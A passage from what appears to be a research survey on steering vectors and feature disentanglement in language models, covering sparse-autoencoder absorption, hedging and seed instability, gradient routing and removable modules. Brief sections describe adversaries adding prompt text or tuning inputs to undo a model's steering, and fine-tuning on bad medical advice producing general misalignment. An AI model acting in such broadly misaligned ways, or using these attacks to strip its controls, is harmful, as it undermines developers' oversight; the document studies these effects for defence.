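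Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at the middle layer for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a difference-in-means vector from 50 pairs of prompts. They then steered the model on 100 other prompts, both with this vector alone and with a random vector at right angles added to it, and used classifiers to score the trait in the outputs. They report the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and treat anything below 0.2 as negligible.

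With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Two independent samples of 100 texts from the same source would differ by about 0.11 on average by chance, so the classifiers detected essentially no difference. With 50 random vectors per trait, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.29.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared two ways of extracting a vector, using either the difference in means or the first principal component (the direction along which the activations on the same prompts varied most). The two vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, but the trait scores never differed by more than a d of about 0.25.

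### Whether the null space explains the results

The null space may contain only the zero vector. A typical model has tens of thousands of logits but only a few thousand coordinates in each activation, so every direction in activation space could affect at least one logit. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept this, but argue that in practice most directions have almost no effect. They estimate that only 57 of 4,096 dimensions matter in Llama and 139 of 2,048 in Qwen.

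Those numbers count the directions in which activations vary from prompt to prompt, not the directions to which the logits respond. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) treats these as separate cases, since a model could respond strongly to a change that its ordinary activations never contain. The counts also come from 200 prompts, and 200 points can vary in at most 199 directions, whatever the model.

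Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, give a direct reason to distrust the estimate. They took models whose reasoning had improved through reinforcement learning and trained steering vectors to reproduce the improvement in the original models. One vector per steered layer, the same for every input, recovered over 85% of the gain on most tasks. Only 1% to 2% of the vectors' squared length lay in the tenth of directions where activations vary most, compared with the 10% expected of a random vector. A method that treats low-variation directions as inert would therefore have excluded nearly all of the space in which this steering worked.

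An approximate null space is still plausible. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a related matrix, which maps a model's input embeddings to its output, has very low effective rank, so a few directions account for most of the computation. But the Jacobian depends on the prompt, so a vector with no effect on one prompt may have a large effect on another. Two steering vectors are fully interchangeable only if their difference has no effect on any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that different prompts share a null space, but do not measure this.

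Venkatesh and Kurapath report in an appendix that their random vectors shifted the logits by 54% to 105% as much as the steering vectors did, so the random vectors were evidently not in the null space. A simpler explanation for the unchanged trait scores is that a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.01 with any given readout. Such a direction would hardly affect formality even if every direction in the layer mattered for something.

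It is also unclear how much the steering itself changed the output, because two vectors that both fail to change formality will get similar formality scores. In an earlier version of the study, on formality, politeness and humour, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered with the random vectors alone. If those vectors were in the null space, they should have had no effect, but they achieved 96% to 102% of the steering vector's score. The abstract of *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, a conference version of the study, presents a similar figure as evidence of equivalence.

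We have no reason to expect a random vector to make text funnier or more polite, so the percentages probably compare raw scores rather than improvements over the unsteered model. If unsteered text scored 0.88 for formality and steered text scored 0.90, a vector that did nothing would achieve about 98% of the steered score. The useful comparison is between the two vectors' improvements, which a ratio of raw scores doesn't show.

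In the earlier version, Venkatesh and Kurapath also reported how closely the scores under the two kinds of steering matched from prompt to prompt. They expected a high correlation if the vectors were equivalent, but with ten random vectors the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. Random sampling of the text may have lowered the correlations, but they are weak evidence that the two vectors produced the same outputs.

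The comparison of extraction methods raises the same doubt. For sentiment in Llama, the two methods produce vectors more than 120 degrees apart. If the difference-in-means vector made the text much more positive, we would expect the other vector, which points largely the opposite way, to make it more negative. The two vectors' similar scores are easier to explain if neither had much effect.

Cai and colleagues provide better evidence that different vectors can have the same effect, because their vectors were shown to work. They trained one set of vectors, then another at right angles to it in every steered layer, then a third at right angles to both, and so on. On a set of science questions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 67.5% correctly with the first set and 62.0% with the eighth. So there was no single direction for answering science questions well, and at least eight nearly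 unrelated ones came close to the best result.

### When the ambiguity matters

Non-uniqueness is harmless if two vectors produce the same outputs on every input. Someone who only wants a warmer model can then use either, though the choice may matter to someone who wants to know how the model represents warmth. But if the vectors have the same effect only on what someone measured, choosing the wrong one can do harm. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles and raise warmth equally, so a developer who scores only warmth will judge them equivalent, even though one makes the model much more sycophantic.

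The proposition about null spaces describes the harmless kind, at least for weak steering on a given prompt. The experiments are closer to the harmful kind, because the vectors had similar effects on one trait and different effects on the logits. Those differences may amount to a few changed words or to worse answers, and a formality classifier can't be used to determine which. The same uncertainty applies to the eight sets of vectors that Cai and colleagues trained, since equal accuracy on science questions is little evidence of what else each set changed.

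Ambiguity that is harmless on a model's ordinary activations can also become harmful when steering changes them. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) studies matrices that translate a model's intermediate activations into predictions of its output. Two different matrices can give nearly identical predictions because their predictions only have to match on activations the model produces. Steering can push activations outside that range, where the predictions may differ. Similarly, two descriptions of a model's features could fit its ordinary activations equally well but differ under steering.

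The clearest example of harmful ambiguity comes from training on bad medical advice. A model can fit such data by giving bad advice only about medicine or by becoming harmful in general. Ordinary training often produces general harmfulness, which is known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict this, and that the general solution is more stable and more efficient than the narrow one. This also weakens the case for treating fine-tuning as an example of good control. Developers can fine-tune a model without knowing its features, but the side effects may surprise them.

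One experiment supports the case for controlling behaviour through a model's outputs. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* adds a penalty to training that grows when the model's predictions change in domains other than medicine. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With this penalty, both trained steering vectors and small changes to the weights produced bad medical advice without causing misaligned answers to general questions. The method did not require finding features for medicine and malice and separating them.

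This comes close to a counterexample to the causal argument, which would be a selective intervention on a model whose features nobody has disentangled. It also improves on cancelling side effects one at a time. The penalty applies to the model's whole next-token distribution, so it can discourage changes in playfulness even if nobody thought to measure it. But the penalty applies only to texts the researchers chose, so they still have to guess which inputs might reveal a side effect.

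## The case for separating only some concepts, or building separation in by training

In the triangle of formality, refusal and past tense, a developer can raise formality without changing refusal if all the side effects fall on the past tense. That is acceptable to someone who cares about refusal but not tense. Some researchers would generalise this approach by separating the target only from a short list of behaviours that must not change and leaving everything else mixed, a deliberate form of partial disentanglement. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues suggest in *Gradient Routing* (2024) that control over "a limited set of safety-critical properties", such as hazardous knowledge or the capacity for deception, might be enough for significant safety guarantees.

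Cloud and colleagues also think developers should build the separation in during training instead of searching for it afterwards.

### Recovering only the chosen concepts

Identifiability theorems usually aim to recover every variable behind the data, and most require about as many datasets as there are variables. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) proved in *Learning Interpretable Concepts* that recovering a chosen few takes far fewer datasets. They assume that each text comes from a list of hidden variables z through a smooth function that never maps two lists to the same text but can otherwise be arbitrarily nonlinear. A concept is a direction a in the space of z, and the text's value for that concept is s = a · z.

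Suppose a rater scores a large collection of texts for formality, with random error of typical size σ, and keeps the ones that score 7. If p(z) is the density of the whole collection, the density of the filtered one is

p₇(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(−(7 − s)²/2σ²)

and the logarithm of the ratio between them is

log p₇(z)/p(z) = −(7 − s)²/2σ² + constant

The term p(z) cancels, so the ratio depends only on formality. A classifier trained to tell filtered texts from unfiltered ones estimates this ratio directly, without a model of the other hidden variables.

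One filtered collection leaves formality ambiguous, because texts with formality 5 and formality 9 have the same ratio. A second collection, of texts that scored 3, removes the ambiguity. Subtracting its log ratio from the first collection's leaves 4s/σ² plus a constant, which recovers formality up to a shift and a change of scale. So one concept takes three datasets, the unfiltered collection and two filtered ones. Typically, n concepts take n + 2 datasets, so 5 concepts among 1,000 hidden variables take 7. Rajendran and colleagues put the usual requirement at about 1,000.

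Correlations between concepts are not a problem here, since they are part of p(z) and cancel with it. A rater who confuses formality with legal language is a bigger problem, because the filter then depends on both, and the method will recover a mix of the two.

The theorem supports partial disentanglement more strongly for measuring concepts than for steering. A developer who can measure formality and refusal can look for a vector that raises one without changing the other, as in the example of warmth and sycophancy. But the theorem leaves everything outside the chosen concepts undetermined, including how the vector affects it.

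The experiments are also small. On synthetic data, Rajendran and colleagues recovered two to four concepts from among three to eight hidden variables, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 between the learned and true values. Their one test on a language model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, covered only truthfulness. They averaged the differences between true and false answers, giving more weight to questions similar to the one being asked. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose from 25.7% to 29.5% with this weighted average and to 28.8% with an ordinary one. The KL divergence from the unsteered model was 0.41 with weighting and 0.27 without, so the small extra gain came with a considerably larger change to the model's predictions. Because the test covered only one concept, it could not show whether the method keeps concepts separate.

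### Taking a steering vector apart

A developer who already has a steering vector might prefer to find out what is in it and discard the unwanted parts. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, explain why the obvious tool, an SAE already trained on the model's activations, works badly for this.

One reason is that a steering vector is an unusual input for an SAE. It is the difference between two average activations, which makes it much shorter than an activation, so the encoder's learned bias dominates the result. Mayne and colleagues made a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in Gemma 2 2B and gave it to a public SAE. The most active latent had a value of 95.0, compared with 89.1 when the input was a vector of zeros, so the steering vector contributed only about 6. Lengthening the vector doesn't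 solve the problem, because the bias offsets a component that nearly every activation contains, and subtracting one average from the other removes that component.

The other reason is that latents cannot be negative. A difference-in-means vector should contain a negative amount of anything more common in the examples without the concept (the negative set). Of the latents that fired on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative set, and the SAE assigns such latents zero. It may also activate the wrong latent. Mayne and colleagues found two latents whose directions had a cosine similarity of −0.82. The vector contained a negative amount of one, which the SAE represented as a positive amount of the other, even though the other rarely fired on the prompts.

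*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by training a new, very small SAE on differences between activations, as sparse shift autoencoders do. Its method, Steering Vector Dissection, has four steps.

1. Run the model on responses with and without the concept, and record the activation at every token. Pair each positive activation with the most similar negative one in the same batch, and subtract. Similar activations tend to share the token itself, so what remains is mostly a difference in context.
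2. Train an SAE with 16 latents on these differences, with about four active at a time. The decoder has no constant term, so every reconstruction is a sum of the latents' directions in non-negative amounts.
3. Steer the model with each direction on ten everyday instructions, and ask a stronger language model to name what changed.
4. Keep the directions that are relevant to the positive examples, whose named effect reappears on other instructions, and that don't duplicate one another. Language models judge all of this too.

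This SAE was trained only on differences, so its inputs are never unusual for it. It also doesn't need negative amounts, since it can learn a direction that points away from a concept.

In the main test, Hiramatsu and colleagues used medical research questions as positive examples and general instructions as negative ones. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each at half and three-quarters of its depth. In the later Qwen layer, four directions passed the filter, representing cell signalling, medical treatment, disease, and discussion of studies and findings. In the same layer, the difference-in-means vector introduced a jumble of subjects, including mouse models and the fuel consumption of heavy traffic.

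To measure this, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered the model on 128 instructions, had a judge name the most prominent new concept each time, and measured how similar the names were. A vector that always introduces the same concept scores close to 1. For comparison, they applied the same filter to singular vectors, which are the orthogonal directions that best summarise the differences, and to single differences picked at random. The table gives average scores, with the number of surviving directions in brackets.

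| Model and depth | Difference in means | Small SAE | Singular vectors | Random differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, half | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.396 (4) | 0.209 (3) |
| Qwen, three-quarters | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.452 (3) | 0.187 (2) |
| Llama, half | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.554 (5) | 0.249 (1) |
| Llama, three-quarters | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.325 (1) | 0.389 (2) |

The SAE's directions were more consistent than the original vector in all four settings, but sparsity may not be the reason. Singular vectors, which involve no sparsity, scored higher in three of the four, though some of them represented subjects that have little to do with medicine, such as climate change. Random differences that passed the filter were also more consistent than the original vector in three settings, so the filter accounts for part of the gain. On a second dataset, which contrasts safe with unsafe responses,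 removing one component from the difference-in-means vector changed the model's behaviour, mainly at the earlier layer.

A direction can be consistent without being selective. The score shows that the treatment direction reliably makes the model bring up treatment, but not whether it also makes the model less accurate or more inclined to refuse. Hiramatsu and colleagues say they use "disentanglement" to mean directions with consistent, interpretable meanings, not in the strict sense. The decomposition is also not unique. With another random seed, six directions survived in each Qwen layer instead of four, on broadly similar themes.

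### Removing noise from a concept vector

Another method keeps the existing SAE but gives it only ordinary activations. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, run every positive and negative example through the SAE separately. They keep the k latents whose average strength differs most between the two sets, zero the rest, decode, and add back the reconstruction error. Then they compute the difference in means as usual. The result is

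v = Σ Δⱼdⱼ + Δε

where the sum covers the k chosen latents, dⱼ is a latent's direction, Δⱼ is the difference in its average strength, and Δε is the difference in average error. Summing over all the latents would give back the ordinary difference-in-means vector. The method therefore removes only latents that hardly differ between the two sets. Amounts can be negative, which solves one of the problems that Mayne and colleagues found.

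Zhao and colleagues tested six concepts, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility, on Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 prompts each and four values of k. They measured how much steering increased the share of answers in the desired direction. With the best k for each concept, denoising improved the difference-in-means vector on five of the six. For sycophancy, steering increased the share by 26 percentage points with denoising and 16 without. But choosing the best of four results overstates the benefit. At any single k, denoising raised the average increase across the six concepts by at most 4 points, or about two prompts in 50, and at k = 5,000 the average fell slightly. When they denoised linear probes instead, the average fell at every k.

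Even when denoising works, it can leave unwanted concepts in place, because they are often not noise. If the formal examples are mostly legal texts, latents for legal language will be among those that differ most, so the method will keep them. To protect a particular behaviour, someone still has to find the latents responsible for it and remove them by hand.

### Whether the list can come first

The main objection to separating only some concepts is that someone has to list them beforehand. Rajendran and colleagues need filtered texts for each concept, and Hiramatsu and colleagues can only find components of the difference between their two datasets. The experts surveyed about emergent misalignment, for example, would not have listed general harmfulness as a side effect of training on bad medical advice.

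Separating only some concepts is more convincing as a way to avoid dangers people already have in mind. A developer who wants to make a model warmer without making it more willing to deceive can list deception as a harm and collect examples of it before steering. A change in something unlisted, such as playfulness, may not matter much. But this protects only against the listed harms, and naming a harm such as deception does not provide examples of every form it takes. Cloud and colleagues partly address the problem of incomplete examples by intervening during training.

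### Routing what the model learns

In ordinary training, each example produces an error signal that can adjust weights throughout the network. Gradient routing leaves the forward computation unchanged but blocks the error signal outside a chosen region for chosen examples, so what the model learns from those examples accumulates in that region.

Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model this way. Whenever the correct next token was "California", they let the error signal pass through only one coordinate of the activation in layers 6 to 18. After training, adding a number to that coordinate steered the model towards text about California. This is close to the ideal of one concept per unit, and it didn't require searching for a direction.

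The tokens most closely aligned with the coordinate also included "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas", which Cloud and colleagues had not routed. They call this effect absorption. Once the region contains something useful for predicting a few routed examples, it also helps to predict related ones, so training puts less pressure on the model to learn the same thing elsewhere. Absorption means that labels may not need to cover every form of a concept. It also makes the control less precise, because a coordinate meant to increase only mentions of California is also aligned with Texas.

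In a larger test, on a model of about 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology to a small block of neurons, then deleted the block. The loss (the model's prediction error) rose by about 1.7 on hazardous biology texts and about 1.9 on general text, so the deletion initially did at least as much damage to everything else as to biology. They then trained the model briefly on general text, and afterwards on two of the biology texts to see whether the knowledge would come back. The loss was still 0.18 higher on biology but only 0.03 higher on general text. The method did separate the biology knowledge, but deleting the block had a selective effect only after the model was retrained.

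Newer versions of the method work better. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a variant that removes biology knowledge with less damage to the model's other knowledge than the original method, and that is less affected by labelling errors than leaving the biology texts out of training. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module to every layer for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Texts on a subject always train its module but only sometimes train the shared network. For some of the general texts, the team also switches on a random module, so that the shared network works equally well with or without it. A developer can delete any module after training.

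Roland and colleagues score a model on a subject by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. In a test on children's stories, their model averaged 0.95 on topics whose modules were kept, and separate models trained only on the permitted topics scored 0.96. On one topic whose module was deleted, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for models that had never seen the topic. Both scores are well above zero because models learn much of what the deleted topic requires from stories on other topics. On realistic data, switching on several modules at once did not degrade performance, which is evidence that the modules interfere little with each other. Such evidence is rare for steering methods.

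These modules turn whole subjects on or off, though. They suit a developer who wants to withhold virology from most users, but are less obviously useful for making a model slightly more formal.

### A separate channel for control

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, separate something else, namely the control signal from the text. An ordinary language model has to infer from the text so far what kind of text it is continuing. If f is the kind of text, then

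p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, f) · p(f | text)

where the sum runs over all the kinds. The last factor depends on the text, so whoever writes the text can influence it. A few sentences in the style of Reddit may put the model into a Reddit mode. If f reaches the model by another route, that factor drops out.

Castillo and colleagues control their 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, through an encoder, a second network as deep and wide as the main one. To make the encoder's vocabulary, they took an SAE for a Gemma model, discarded the latents that were uninterpretable or fired too rarely or too often, and grouped near-duplicates. This left 844 units, which together cover 7,208 latents. They cut the training texts into short segments and labelled each with some units that were active in it and some that were not. The encoder takes these labels as input, and the main network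 uses the encoder's output through cross-attention, which lets one network draw on the activations of another. The encoder receives nothing from the main network, so the text cannot change the control signal.

They also spliced together segments from different documents, which made the earlier text less useful for predicting what came next and forced the model to rely on the labels. When nobody is steering, the model predicts the labels for the next segment itself. A user steers by blending those predictions with a setting for the desired concept.

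The comparisons use concepts from Wu and colleagues' benchmark. They include an older model, Pythia-2.8B, which Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned on similar conversations. Mancelle-3B responded more strongly than Pythia did to prompts, difference-in-means vectors, linear probes or fine-tuning for each concept, except when difference-in-means steering was strong enough to ruin the text. It responded about as strongly as two much better-trained models, Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, did to prompts, though its answers were worse overall.

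Mancelle-3B's advantage was clearest when an adversary added text to the prompt to undo the steering. It kept 88% to 92% of its concept score, while prompted Qwen kept 26% and prompted SmolLM3 kept 19%. But a version of Pythia trained to follow steering instructions in its prompt kept 85%, and had steered more strongly to begin with. When the attacker could tune the model's input vectors directly instead of choosing words, the trained Pythia models kept 33% to 42%, while Mancelle-3B kept at least 81%. An attacker who could also write into Mancelle-3B's inner layers removed most of its steering.

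This shows that a control can still produce its target concept when the text interferes, but it is not evidence that the controls are separate from one another. The scores cover the target concept, fluency and how well the answer follows the instruction, so they would not reveal whether turning up a unit for legal language also turned up formality. The training objective does not penalise such an effect either. The two units will often be active in the same segments, so the model may well learn to treat one as a sign of the other. Users can mark formality as inactive while turning up legal language, but training will have included few texts with that combination.

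### A layer of named concepts

Concept-bottleneck models force predictions to pass through concepts that people have labelled. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* presents an 8-billion-parameter example, Steerling-8B, trained on text that the company had annotated with a library of over 33,000 concepts. Just before the output, the model splits its activation into three parts,

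h = k + u + ε

where k is a weighted sum of directions for the labelled concepts, u is a weighted sum of directions for concepts the model finds for itself, and ε is whatever remains. The output scores are a linear function of h, so anyone can compute exactly how much each concept contributed to a token. Each concept's direction is one of the model's own parameters, and steering adds that direction to the activations without having to estimate it from examples.

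Training penalises covariance between k and u, which discourages the unlabelled part from duplicating the labelled part but doesn't separate the labelled concepts from each other. Their 33,000 directions must overlap in a layer with only a few thousand dimensions, although Guide Labs argues that the design avoids superposition because each concept has its own learned direction.

In Guide Labs' own example, subtracting the direction for academic and commercial publishing lowered the scores of tokens such as "ISBN" and "Publisher", as intended, but raised those of unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints", whose output weights happened to point in the opposite direction. The company fixed this by subtracting the concept's contribution only from tokens whose scores it would have raised. Defenders of entangled features recommend the same approach of constraining side effects after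 someone has noticed them.

Gradient routing can isolate a few subjects well enough for a developer to delete them, whereas a concept bottleneck covers thousands of concepts that can overlap.

### Whether built-in separation survives at scale

Nobody has shown that separation built in by training works in the largest models. The largest models discussed here have 8 billion parameters (concept bottleneck), 5 billion (removable modules) and 3 billion (control channel). The trends so far are encouraging. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that deleting a module reduced performance on the removed subject more as the models grew, while performance on other subjects still fell only slightly. Guide Labs reports that labelled and unlabelled concepts also separate more cleanly with more compute, and that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the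 benchmark average for similar-sized models trained on 2 to 16 times as much. Anthropic, which collaborated on the removable modules, calls those results preliminary, has not used the method in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

Cost may be as much of an obstacle as scale. Castillo and colleagues reused the same 54 billion tokens for nearly ten passes because labelling was expensive, and they estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much computation as the training itself. Mistakes in the list of concepts also become harder to correct, because adding a missing concept may mean training the model again, whereas a new steering vector can be computed the same day. Castillo and colleagues therefore chose a broad vocabulary, so that users could describe a new concept as a combination of existing units. They also trained a small add-on that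 turns a one-sentence description into such a combination. On concepts it had not seen, its settings had an average cosine similarity of 0.41 with those computed from labelled examples, compared with 0.03 for matching the description to the units' labels.

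## Whether sparse autoencoders find the model's real features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work on a finished model and need no labels, so they avoid the main drawbacks of building separation into a model. Their value for control depends on whether their latents match features the model uses, and SAE training doesn't measure this. An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately from a few latents without having found the model's features.

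### Splitting and absorption

A small dictionary may have one latent for mathematics where a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry, which is called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it in *A is for Absorption* using the first letter of a word, a concept that is easy to check. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found separate latents for words starting with capital and lower-case L.

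To count splits, they trained a classifier for each letter on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on up to fifteen. They recorded a split whenever adding a latent raised the classifier's F1 score (which reflects both misses and false alarms) by more than 0.03. SAEs with fewer active latents per token split letters more often.

Splitting does little harm to someone who finds all the pieces, since they can clamp both L latents together. Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose that the activation for "lamp" is w_L, the direction for starting with L, and that the activation for "lion" is w_L + w_lion. The two directions have length one and are at right angles. An SAE can then represent the two words perfectly in either of these ways:

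| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the L latent | w_L | w_L |
| Direction of the lion latent | w_lion | w_L + w_lion |
| Active on "lamp" | L | L |
| Active on "lion" | L and lion | lion only |
| Sparsity penalty on "lion" | 2λ | 1.41λ |

The penalty here is the one Templeton and colleagues used, which multiplies each latent's strength by the length of its direction. If the penalty counts active latents instead, absorption lowers the count from two to one. In both cases, the SAE reduces its loss by making the L latent fire on every L word except "lion". The encoder can easily do this by computing the L latent as the dot product of the activation with w_L − w_lion, which is 1 for "lamp" and 0 for "lion".

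This works only because "lion" always starts with L. If the lion feature sometimes occurred without the L feature, the combined direction would reconstruct those activations incorrectly. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when a specific feature could occur only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

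Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in one of the Gemma Scope SAEs. Its latent for words starting with S fires on most such words but not on "short", which has its own latent. The "short" latent has a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's tendency to name S as the first letter of "short". After they removed the S component from the latent, switching it off had little effect.

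To measure how common this is, they looked for words whose first letter a linear probe identified correctly but on which none of the letter's own latents fired. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent aligned slightly with the probe's direction and affected the model's answer far more than any other latent did. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe got right. They consider it an underestimate because it misses cases where several latents absorb the feature together or where one of the letter's own latents still fires weakly.

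Chanin and colleagues applied this measure to the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and to SAEs they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Every SAE they tested showed absorption. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. A wider dictionary has more room for specific latents such as "lion", and each of these can stop a general latent from firing on some inputs where it should.

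### Hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, it mixes part of one feature into the latent for the other.

Suppose that 30% of texts are formal but not legal, 10% are both, and the rest are neither. The directions for formality and legal language are at right angles, and the SAE has only one latent for the two. If the latent points along formality alone, (1, 0), it reconstructs the texts that are only formal perfectly but leaves a squared error of 1 on every legal text, which averages 0.1 over all texts. The best single direction is about (0.96, 0.29), which lowers the average error to 0.07. Steering with that latent adds about 0.3 units of legal language for every unit of formality.

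A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this example, because the mixed latent fires on exactly the same texts as a pure one would. Chanin and colleagues found that in toy models, a strong penalty could prevent the mixing if the two features were only weakly correlated and each sometimes occurred alone. If the features were negatively correlated, the latent contained a negative amount of the second feature.

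To detect hedging in real SAEs, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. Any old latents that had been hedging should then lose whatever they contained of the features that the new latents took over. In one case, a new latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most was one for "rel", an attribute used in those links. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested.

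Hedging threatens steering more directly than absorption does, because it mixes other features into the latent's direction. In the "lamp" and "lion" example, absorption leaves the general latent's direction clean and only makes it fire at the wrong times. The usual remedies conflict, since widening the dictionary reduces hedging but makes absorption more likely.

### Whether different runs find the same latents

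If SAEs recovered the model's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same latents in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They called a feature shared if both methods chose the same pair and the pair's cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder.

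Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents were meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict with 86.5% accuracy which texts would activate it. The closest latent in the other SAE fired on single characters inside longer words. So a latent with a clear meaning may still be missing when the SAE is trained again.

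Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs that penalise the strength of each latent than between TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest latents for each token. Longer training also increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Earlier studies of the penalised type, with smaller dictionaries, had found over 90% overlap on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Overlap within Gemma Scope is weak evidence of stability because, as Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose, every SAE in the collection started from the same seed.

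In an earlier version of the work, Paulo and Belrose (2025) attributed the differences to the SAE's loss function, which has many local optima where training can stop. This obstacle is separate from Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem. Even if one dictionary has the lowest possible loss, training may produce a different one.

The percentages may overstate how much the differences matter. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the latents that recur across seeds account for most of the autoencoder's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Most of the others respond to rare, superficial patterns in text and individually have little effect. In an artificial model, different runs found the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it into different latents, much as the same plane can be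 described with different pairs of axes.

That is reassuring for steering with a common, stable latent, but less so for controlling a rare but dangerous behaviour, because a feature that seldom occurs can have little effect on average and still matter a great deal when it does occur.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that seed dependence partly results from poor design and training choices. They measured consistency as the average similarity between matched latents, and reached 0.80 with TopK SAEs on a language model's activations. This figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because it doesn't mean that 80% of the features are shared. In a later version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, they ask researchers to report consistency routinely, alongside sparsity and reconstruction error.

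### Whether larger dictionaries reach basic units

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call the units of such a dictionary canonical, meaning that they are unique, complete (with no feature missing) and atomic (impossible to break down further).

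One way to test whether an SAE is complete is to move latents into it one at a time from a larger SAE. If the smaller SAE then reconstructs activations more accurately, the new latent added information it was missing. If it reconstructs them less accurately, it already had a similar latent and now counts the same information twice. In a comparison of GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, the latents that helped were mostly those with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE. There were 657 latents below that threshold, including one for the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, and the same method found new latents at each of the next three doublings in size.

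Larger dictionaries may not converge, because they don't only add missing features. They also combine features that they could have kept separate. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, which occur independently. An SAE with six latents, one for each feature, needs two of them to describe a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can give each combination its own latent, so it needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine latents, although the model has only six features.

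Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with E. When given the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked out the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of smaller SAEs trained directly on the model.

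The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may also contain something specific to Einstein. A combined latent is not always a problem for control. Einstein was a German-born scientist, so steering towards him should bring in both attributes. But a latent that combines "blue" and "square" is a problem for a developer who wants more squares without making them all blue.

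Leask and colleagues tested only GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and none of their SAEs was nearly as large as the one for Claude 3 Sonnet. They are unsure whether canonical units exist and recommend choosing the dictionary size that works best for the task.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that absorption and splitting come from a short-sighted training objective and that a simple change reduces both. A Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size. In their main experiment the smallest consisted of the first 2,048 latents, the next of the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. Training adds up the reconstruction errors of all of them:

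Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

where ĥₘ is the activation rebuilt from the first m latents only.

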